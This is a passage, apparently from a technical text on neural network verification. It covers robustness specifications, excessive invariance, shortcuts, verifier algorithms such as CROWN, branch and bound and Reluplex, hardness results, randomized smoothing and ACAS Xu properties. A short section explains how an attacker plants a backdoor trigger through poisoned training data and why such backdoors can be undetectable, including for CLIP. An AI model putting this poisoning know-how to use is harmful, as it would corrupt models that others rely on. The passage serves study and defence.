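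Running the network backwards on the scores from one image and the outputs not used for classification from another produced a picture that looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. The network classified about as well as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152.

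Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. If a few features are enough to predict the training labels, this loss does not train the network to use the others. To fix this, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to make that impossible, so that information about the class has to go into the scores.

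Training for local robustness can make excessive invariance worse, as the two-pixel classifier shows. At ε = 0.06, the specification for (0.6, 0.5) requires the answer "left" for every image in the square around it, including (0.54, 0.56). But the right pixel is brighter in that image, so the classifier violated the specification by answering correctly. A network that met the specification would misclassify the image.

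Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalize the argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign image x to a different class. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a network that is robust at ε must make a mistake. If ε is smaller, the training does not cover larger changes, some of which people may consider harmless. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an L2 distance of 19, the same as adding barely visible noise, so no single L2 limit can exclude the first change and allow the second.

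They tested this on MNIST by altering digits within a fixed L-infinity limit, ε. They altered 100 images with a program and 50 more by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. At ε = 0.4, people gave a different label from the original to 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under any perturbation of that size. It kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was mathematically correct, but the specification required the label to stay the same under any change within 0.4, even if the change altered the digit.

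The same problem affects the accuracies above 93% measured with attacks or proved for MNIST at ε = 0.3. At this ε, people relabelled 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. On the relabelled images, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained one never did. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse on these tests than undefended ones.

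Such networks can still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, for example, that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and that small changes cannot remove it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

Recent vision-language models are similarly insensitive, though not because of adversarial training. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited images of familiar objects to show the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, and asked 16 models to count the parts. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the original images and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the object's usual count in 77% of their errors on edited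 images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the originals, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited images.

The researchers had switched reasoning off, so these scores may understate how well the models count in normal use. Turning reasoning on for four open models raised accuracy on edited images by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Telling models that some images might be altered raised that accuracy by 4.3 points across all 16 models.

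### Rotations, shifts and corruptions

A small L-infinity limit excludes even a one-pixel shift, which can turn black pixels at the edge of a stroke white. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, described rotations and shifts with three numbers instead. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv.

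In one test, researchers rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. They tried 775 combinations on a grid for each image and counted the image as a failure if the network misclassified any of them. By this measure, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

A gradient search was a much weaker attack than the grid, even with only three numbers to choose, because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary. Testing these networks only with projected gradient descent, which is very effective at finding small pixel changes that cause errors, would therefore have made them look much more reliable than they were. Adversarial training in the L-infinity norm did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts. The best ImageNet defence trained on the worst of ten random transformations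 of each image and took a majority vote over several transformed copies of the input. It kept 56% accuracy against the grid, compared with 34% for training on random rotations and shifts.

Larger training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel, as a slight turn of the camera would. Some one-pixel shift changed the predicted class of 6.5% of images for DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and 14.6% for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The networks' internal representations were less stable. When they were used to find the most similar picture in a collection, a one-pixel shift could change the result for about 40% of images in both models.

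Their remedy scores every possible crop with a fixed rule and gives the network only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. With this remedy, the share of images whose class could change fell to 1.3% for DINOv2, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The remedy also has a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the network.

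There is less evidence on rotation in newer models. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *RotBench* that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could not reliably tell a 90° rotation from a 270° one. But the models were asked to name the rotation, and a model could fail at that and still recognise the objects. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests image descriptions and reports that rotation disrupted Gemma-3's, but that training on rotated images corrected the problem. Because this result comes from one model, it is weak evidence about others.

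Networks trained on clean photographs used to do poorly on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and compression, which Hendrycks and Dietterich collected in 2019 in a test called ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that images scraped from the web already contain such corruptions, so high scores may only mean that a model saw them in training. They invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, though many other models did far worse.

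On this evidence, corruptions are no longer a general weakness of the best image classifiers, but a model can still be confident in a wrong answer about a corrupted image. In an example from *Know What You do Not Know*, Claude correctly placed a photograph in Kyoto with 90% confidence. After the researchers blurred it heavily, Claude placed it at Lake Como with 75% confidence.

### Texture, background and other shortcuts

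A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the label means. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks use texture as a shortcut, using pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the class of the texture, while people chose the shape. Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images had already suggested that networks rely more on texture than on shape. Erasing repeated copies of a pattern from those images often lowered confidence slightly, although a real object would rarely contain so many copies of the same part.

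Backgrounds can have a similar effect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including o3 and Gemini-2.5 Pro, on altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the originals correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy when counting in the altered images. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the background was partly responsible for the models giving the familiar answer. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) explains that stray text and symbols can also mislead vision-language models because their web training data link such marks with particular classes.

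Ordinary test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a high score does not show that a network avoids them. In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model could use only the wording of the questions and the structure of the test, but it beat the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

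### Backdoors

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a shortcut. Suppose the attacker adds a small white square to the corner of 1% of the training images and labels them all "7". The network can then learn to classify digits as usual but output "7" whenever the square is present. This hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger.

Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so a network with a backdoor can score as well on them as one without. Guessing the trigger is impractical because even a 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey levels per pixel can hold about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, and it fits in 676 positions on an MNIST image. A guided search is more likely to succeed, since patterns similar to the trigger often work too, but a failed search would not show that the network has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic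 assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect just by running the network on inputs.

Newer models can also be backdoored. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) presents an attack on CLIP's image encoder, which developers fine-tune to build their own classifiers.

### Why these failures are hard to specify

A verifier needs a precondition that a program can evaluate, and nobody can write one that covers every image of a cat.

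Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity has the same difficulty. If a distance always placed an image closer to every image of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because the nearest example would always be of the right class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

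Local robustness gets around this by starting from an image a person has labelled and assuming the label holds for nearby images. But real attackers need not keep their changes small. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who wants to evade automatic detection. The streamer can crop the video or film it from a television screen, because viewers will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the match. Only a person can judge whether a given change leaves the match easy enough to follow.

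### Input sets that a verifier could use

Failures under rotation and shift are the easiest of these to state formally, because three numbers with known ranges describe the transformation. The grid search of Engstrom and colleagues tested angles 2° apart, and a proof would also have to cover every angle in between. One way is to split the range into short intervals and compute each pixel's lowest and highest values in each interval. These limits define a box containing every rotated image in the interval, so a proof for the box covers all of them. But the box also contains images that no rotation produces, and the network may fail on one of those. Shorter intervals reduce the number of extra images but require more proofs.

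Some corruptions need only one number. If b is a blurred copy of image x, the mixtures

(1 − t)·x + t·b, with t between 0 and 1,

form a straight line, which the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur can follow exactly through a ReLU network. The mixtures only approximate what happens as a camera goes out of focus.

If a backdoor's trigger is known to fit in a 3 × 3 patch, the precondition can let those nine pixels take any value and fix all the others. Checking every position of the patch on one MNIST image takes 676 proofs, which would still not rule out a larger or more diffuse trigger. The same approach can test whether a network relies on the background, by fixing the object's pixels and letting the others vary. However, this precondition is too broad, because it allows backgrounds that contain a second animal.

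A generative model can describe richer variation. It is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. If z₀ produces a picture of a cat, the specification is

{ ‖z − z₀‖∞ ≤ ε } x ← G(z); r ← f(x) { class(r) = cat }

A verifier can treat G and the classifier f as one larger network. Small changes to z might alter the cat's pose or the lighting, which would change the pixels by more than a small pixel limit allows. But G cannot produce every image of a cat, and some of its outputs may not show a cat at all. The specification therefore includes a trained network's mistakes, as it does with the neuron patterns of Geng and colleagues.

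For meaningless images, the postcondition can require low confidence instead of a particular class. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes such guarantees, including earlier ones for small balls around random noise. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves an upper limit on confidence around each unfamiliar sample while aiming to preserve ordinary accuracy. These proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen samples, and an evolved image can lie far from all of them.

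Excessive invariance is the hardest of these failures to state as a property to verify, because the precondition would have to contain exactly the changes that give an image a new true class. Tramèr and colleagues had to ask people which altered digits had changed class, and Alzahrani and colleagues checked every edited picture by hand.

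## How a verifier proves a property or finds a counterexample

A precondition usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't settle a specification by running the network on each one. It has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main algorithms do this. The precondition allows x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2, and the network computes

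z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁),

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂),

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

The output m is the correct class's score minus the rival class's score, and the property is that m stays positive for every allowed input. This is a case of local robustness, because the allowed inputs are exactly the points within an L-infinity distance of 1 from the point (0, 1), which has a margin of 1.5.

A verifier can prove the property by computing a lower bound on m and checking that it is positive. The algorithms differ in how they compute the bound and in what they do when it is not positive.

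### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a range for each quantity from the ranges before it:

1. z₁ lies between −1 and 3, and z₂ lies between −3 and 1.
2. The ReLUs replace negative values with zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
3. The smallest h₁ and the largest h₂ together give m ≥ 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

A lower bound of −0.5 doesn't prove the property or show that it fails, because m may never get that low. In fact, h₂ reaches 1 only at the input (1, 0), where h₁ is also 1. Interval propagation records the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together.

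Interval analysis is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. The verifier encloses the allowed inputs in a simple shape, then computes for each layer a shape that encloses everything the layer could output. With intervals, these shapes are boxes. Albarghouthi also covers zonotopes and polyhedra. Zonotopes express several quantities in terms of shared unknowns, so they can record that z₁ and z₂ both rise with x₁. Polyhedra can be defined by any linear inequalities.

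### Linear relaxation

Suppose a verifier knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases it is linear. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier can enclose it between two straight lines:

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For h₂, with l = −3 and u = 1, it is (z₂ + 3)/4. For h₁, take the lower line with α = 1/4. Since m rises with h₁ and falls with h₂, a lower bound on m needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

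m ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/4 − (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4 + 0.5 = x₂/2 − 0.25.

Since x₂ is never negative, m is at least −0.25. This bound is tighter than −0.5 because the two x₁ terms cancel, which they cannot do once intervals replace them. It still does not prove the property.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into a general method called CROWN:

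1. Compute a range for the input of every neuron, one layer at a time.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each neuron with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative.
4. Express the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Minimise this linear expression over the allowed inputs.

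The last step has an exact formula, because the minimum of a·x + c over an L-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀ is a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aᵢ|. In the example, a = (0, 0.5), c = −0.25, x₀ = (0, 1) and ε = 1, which gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 again. CROWN also handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. It computed bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

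The bound depends strongly on the slope α. In the example, it is −0.25 − |α − 1/4|, so α = 0 gives −0.5 and α = 1 gives −1. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the two lines around a ReLU to be parallel, which forces α = 3/4 for h₁ and gives −0.75, a worse bound than interval propagation gives.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) chooses the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, a method now called α-CROWN. In the example, the gradient at α = 1 is −1, so the ascent lowers α until it reaches 1/4. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the ascent stops before finding the best slopes, though it may be looser.

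Many earlier verifiers used linear programming, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. They required h to satisfy h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line's bound simultaneously, which confines each unstable ReLU to a triangle. In the example, the relaxed minimum is again −0.25, reached at (0, 0), where the triangle allows h₂ to be 0.75 although its true value is 0. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such a linear program because its slopes also affect the ranges computed for inner neurons. The linear program must keep those ranges fixed, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear.

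### Splitting the problem

Since no choice of slopes proves the property, the verifier splits the inputs according to the sign of z₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ is 0 and m = h₁ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The lower line for h₁ with α = 1 gives m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 2x₂ + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

Every allowed input belongs to one of the two cases, so m is always at least 0.5 and the proof is complete. Both bounds are exact, since m is 0.5 at (−1, 0) and at (1, 0). The slope had to change because, with α still at 1/4, the bound in the second case would have stayed at −0.25.

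Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Compute a lower bound on m for the current region, and discard the region if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise, run the network on promising inputs from the region, and stop if one of them is a counterexample.
3. If none is, choose an unstable ReLU and divide the region into a part where it is on and a part where it is off.
4. Treat each part in the same way. The property is proved once no regions remain.

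If the constant 0.5 in the network is changed to −0.1, the property becomes false and the search can end with a counterexample. The relaxed bound becomes x₂/2 − 0.85, which is lowest where x₂ = 0, so inputs there are natural candidates for a counterexample. At (−1, 0), both ReLUs are off and m is −0.1, which refutes the property. In the original network, m is 0.5 at the same input, so the verifier has to continue splitting.

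The order of the splits can change how many the verifier needs. If it had split on h₁ first, the best relaxed bound in the half where h₁ is on would still have been −0.25, and it would have had to split on h₂ as well. One common rule for choosing a split, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. Another, filtered smart branching, runs a quick bound calculation on the few most promising splits and chooses the best.

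A verifier can also divide the input ranges. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes with relaxed bounds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which also proves the property. The method suits controllers with few inputs but not images, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

### Keeping track of the splits

Xu and colleagues proved that simple bound propagation does not always succeed, even after the verifier splits every unstable ReLU and the network is linear in each region.

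Suppose a verifier splits the example on both neurons and considers the region where h₁ is off and h₂ is on. There, m = 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂). The region requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and the only point in the box that satisfies both is (0, 0), where m is 0.5. If the verifier ignores these constraints and minimises the formula over the whole original box, it gets −0.5 at (1, 0), where h₁ is on. It then can't decide whether the property holds, and it has no neuron left to split.

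Xu and colleagues called a linear-programming solver in such cases, since it can take the split conditions into account. That restored completeness but was slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in bound propagation. Because x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this region, adding any non-negative multiple β of it to m can only lower the value:

m ≥ 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂) + β·(x₁ + x₂).

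With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. The verifier optimises β along with α, and again every allowed value gives a valid bound.

The table shows average results for 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per property.

| Bounding method | Choice of split | Time | Regions examined | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
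| α-CROWN, with linear programming when needed | BaBSR | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | Filtered smart branching | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The fastest verifier examined about 200 times as many regions as the one based on linear programming, in a twentieth of the time. Part of that gain comes from hardware, since bound propagation runs on graphics processors and linear-programming solvers mostly do not. The figures also come from several papers, whose experiments ran on different machines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that grew out of this work, reports that it can process tens of thousands of regions at once.

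### Mixed-integer encodings

Instead of writing a special program for networks, one can translate the question for a general solver. A mixed-integer program consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, the translation adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. For h₂, the last two become h₂ ≤ a and h₂ ≤ z₂ + 3(1 − a). A solver that minimises m under these constraints returns 0.5, the true minimum.

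If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding's inequalities allow exactly the points inside the triangle. At z₂ = 0, for example, a = 3/4 allows h₂ = 0.75, the same false value as before. Solvers typically start with this relaxed problem and then branch on a, which is also a form of branch and bound. According to the developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. For larger ones, it uses bound propagation and branching, with extra linear constraints called cutting planes that remove some of the impossible points a relaxation allows.

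### SMT solvers and Reluplex

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers determine whether a logical combination of statements, such as linear inequalities, can be true. A ReLU becomes a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

The verifier adds the precondition and the negation of the property, here m ≤ 0, as constraints. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the input among those values is a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a naive solver may have to examine all 2ⁿ combinations for a network with n ReLUs.

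To avoid most of these choices, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, in *Reluplex*. The simplex method starts from trial values and adjusts them until every variable is within its limits. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and allows them to disagree for a while. On the example, a run could begin like this:

1. Set every variable except m to 0. This makes m = 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.
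2. Raise h₂ to 0.5, so that m = 0. Now h₂ disagrees with z₂, which is still 0.
3. Raise x₁ to 0.5, so that z₂ = 0.5. This also raises z₁ to 0.5, which no longer agrees with h₁ = 0.
4. Raise h₁ to 0.5. Now m is 0.5 again.

Such repairs could continue for a long time, so Reluplex splits on a ReLU after repairing it a set number of times, five in the experiments. It can often avoid splitting by tightening the limits on the variables. Since h₁ is at least 0, m ≤ 0 requires h₂ to be at least 0.5. This means h₂ is on and x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5. Since x₂ is not negative, x₁ is at least 0.5, so h₁ is on as well. But then m = 2x₂ + 0.5, which can't be 0 or less. This proves the property without any splits. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

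Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple queries, all of which had solutions, about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Within four hours, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 found none of the solutions, Yices and MathSat found two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, found three. Reluplex found all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. The SMT solvers were at a disadvantage because they used exact arithmetic, which is slower than the rounded arithmetic Reluplex used. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the rounding, their program does not strictly guarantee soundness, even though they proved the underlying algorithm sound.

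### Soundness and completeness

A verifier based on lower bounds is sound if its bound never exceeds the true minimum. Interval propagation and CROWN are sound but incomplete, because their bounds can be negative whether or not the property holds. In the example, they would have to return "unknown".

Branch and bound on ReLUs is complete if it takes the split conditions into account, because a network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting must end. In practice, complete verifiers can still run out of time before reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network on 200 images at an L-infinity ε of 0.3. CROWN alone proved robustness for 1.0% of the images, in a tenth of a second each. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, in 21 seconds on average. An attack showed that at most 76.5% could be robust, so 6% of the images had neither a proof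 nor a counterexample.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for all the others. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

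The first half of the proof has to show that there is a certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself, but they did not show that its coordinates can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether an input with that pattern violates the property. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs. If there are no ReLUs, the problem is a linear program.

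The second half encodes a Boolean formula as a network. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0:

- "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
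- The output adds up the values of the k clauses, so it equals k only if every clause is true.

Take the clause "A or B or not C". If A and B are false and C is true, all three terms are 0, so the clause has the value 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. If A and B are true and C is false, the terms add up to 3, so the value is 1 − max(0, −2) = 1.

The difficulty is that a precondition made of linear inequalities allows every value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to exclude values in between, but it did not work. With its tolerance set to 0.1, for example, it accepts an input of 0.5. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

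max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only if x is 0 or 1. If the specification forbids outputs in which this circuit gives 0 for every input and the clauses add up to k, then a counterexample to it is a satisfying assignment. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. (Katz and colleagues also repaired the circuit in a later version, in a slightly different way.)

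Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs and H hidden layers of n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(H·d) linear pieces, and a verifier could check each one. They showed that no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Even approximating a network's largest output to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

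### What worst-case hardness implies

Unless P = NP, any sound verifier must take more than polynomial time on some networks or give up without an answer. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known proof method gives every true property a short proof. In a branch-and-bound proof, the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

But these results concern the hardest networks, and training is unlikely to produce one that encodes a difficult Boolean formula. A collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 such networks with about 1.5 million splits in total. They ran out of time trying to prove the same property for four others, so networks of similar design and size were not equally hard to verify.

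*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that networks can remain hard to verify after a little random noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty does not always depend on exact coincidences among those weights. The construction turns a formula with k clauses into a network whose largest output is (k − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Distinguishing formulas with u = 0 from those with u at least k/10 is NP-hard, and the largest outputs in these two cases differ by at least k/30. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 in every weight is very unlikely to close this gap. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, it follows that no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian explicitly does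 not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the analysis of individual neurons by changing the classifier. Given a network f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard guarantee in 2019. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, then g does not change its answer for any perturbation with an L2 size below

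R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). The reason is that moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A shift of length t can lower the top class's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ) at worst, and this stays above one half as long as t is less than R.

For the two-input network at (0, 1) with σ = 0.5, m is positive for about 99.73% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9973) is about 2.79, the radius is 0.5 × 2.79, or about 1.39. This guarantee covers the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. At (0.3, −0.3), which is only 1.33 away, f gives m = −0.1 and misclassifies the input, but g is still correct because most noisy copies get the correct class. (The point also lies outside the precondition proved earlier, which required x₂ to be at least 0.) Getting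 the guarantee therefore requires deploying g, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

In practice, p_A is unknown and has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, then p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. This gives a radius of 3.81σ, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence.

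The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound. It most naturally guarantees robustness in the L2 norm, but a perturbation within a small L-infinity limit can have a much larger L2 size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The smoothed classifier would need an L2 radius at least that large to guarantee robustness at the L-infinity limit.

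## Properties beyond robustness that have been stated and checked

A verifier can check properties other than local robustness if they can be written as conditions that a solver accepts. In their 2018 catalogue, Leofante and colleagues gave a formula for each of their three kinds of property: invariance, invertibility and equivalence. In the formulas, ν is the network, pre(x) means x is a permitted input, and post(y) means y is a permitted output.

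### The 2018 catalogue

Invariance means that every permitted input gives a permitted output:

for every x and y: (pre(x) and y = ν(x)) ⇒ post(y).

The arrow stands for "implies". Local robustness is a special case.

Invertibility is supposed to mean that a permitted output comes from some permitted input. The paper prints it as

for every y there is an x such that: (post(y) and y = ν(x)) ⇒ pre(x).

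An implication is true whenever its first part is false. To satisfy this formula for a given y, one can therefore pick any x that the network does not map to y. The formula holds for every network that can give at least two different outputs, so proving it establishes nothing. The next sentence of the paper gives the form that was meant. For a given output p, the task is to find an input e such that

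post(p) and p = ν(e) and pre(e).

The two-input network used earlier to explain the algorithms shows the difference. Its output m is at least 0.5 for every permitted input, so no permitted input produces 0.2, and the form with "and" is false for p = 0.2. The input (0.15, −0.15) produces 0.2, but the precondition excludes it because x₂ is negative. The printed formula is true for y = 0.2 because the input (0, 1) produces 1.5 instead.

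Equivalence compares two networks, ν and ν′:

for every x, y and w: (pre(x) and y = ν(x) and post(y) and w = ν′(x) and post(w)) ⇒ y = w.

If exact equality is too strict, ‖y − w‖ < ε can replace y = w. This formula has a smaller gap. It misses disagreements where one network gives a permitted output and the other a forbidden one, because its first part is then false. Leaving out the two post conditions closes the gap.

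The catalogue's table lists sixteen papers under invariance but only two under invertibility and one under equivalence. The equivalence paper dealt only with binarised networks, whose weights and activations take just two values. Members of one group co-wrote that paper and one of the two on invertibility, so almost nobody else was working on either property. In their invertibility paper, a solver generated images of porous materials that a binarised network mapped to a required physical behaviour. Leofante and colleagues thought that proving the opposite, that no input produces a given output, could help engineers debug a network before releasing it.

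### Ten rules for avoiding collisions

The best-known invariance properties concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for this system. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

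| Rule | Situation | Requirement | Networks checked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 |
| 2 | Same as rule 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | The advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 45 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | The advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 45 |
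| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | Strong left | 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 |

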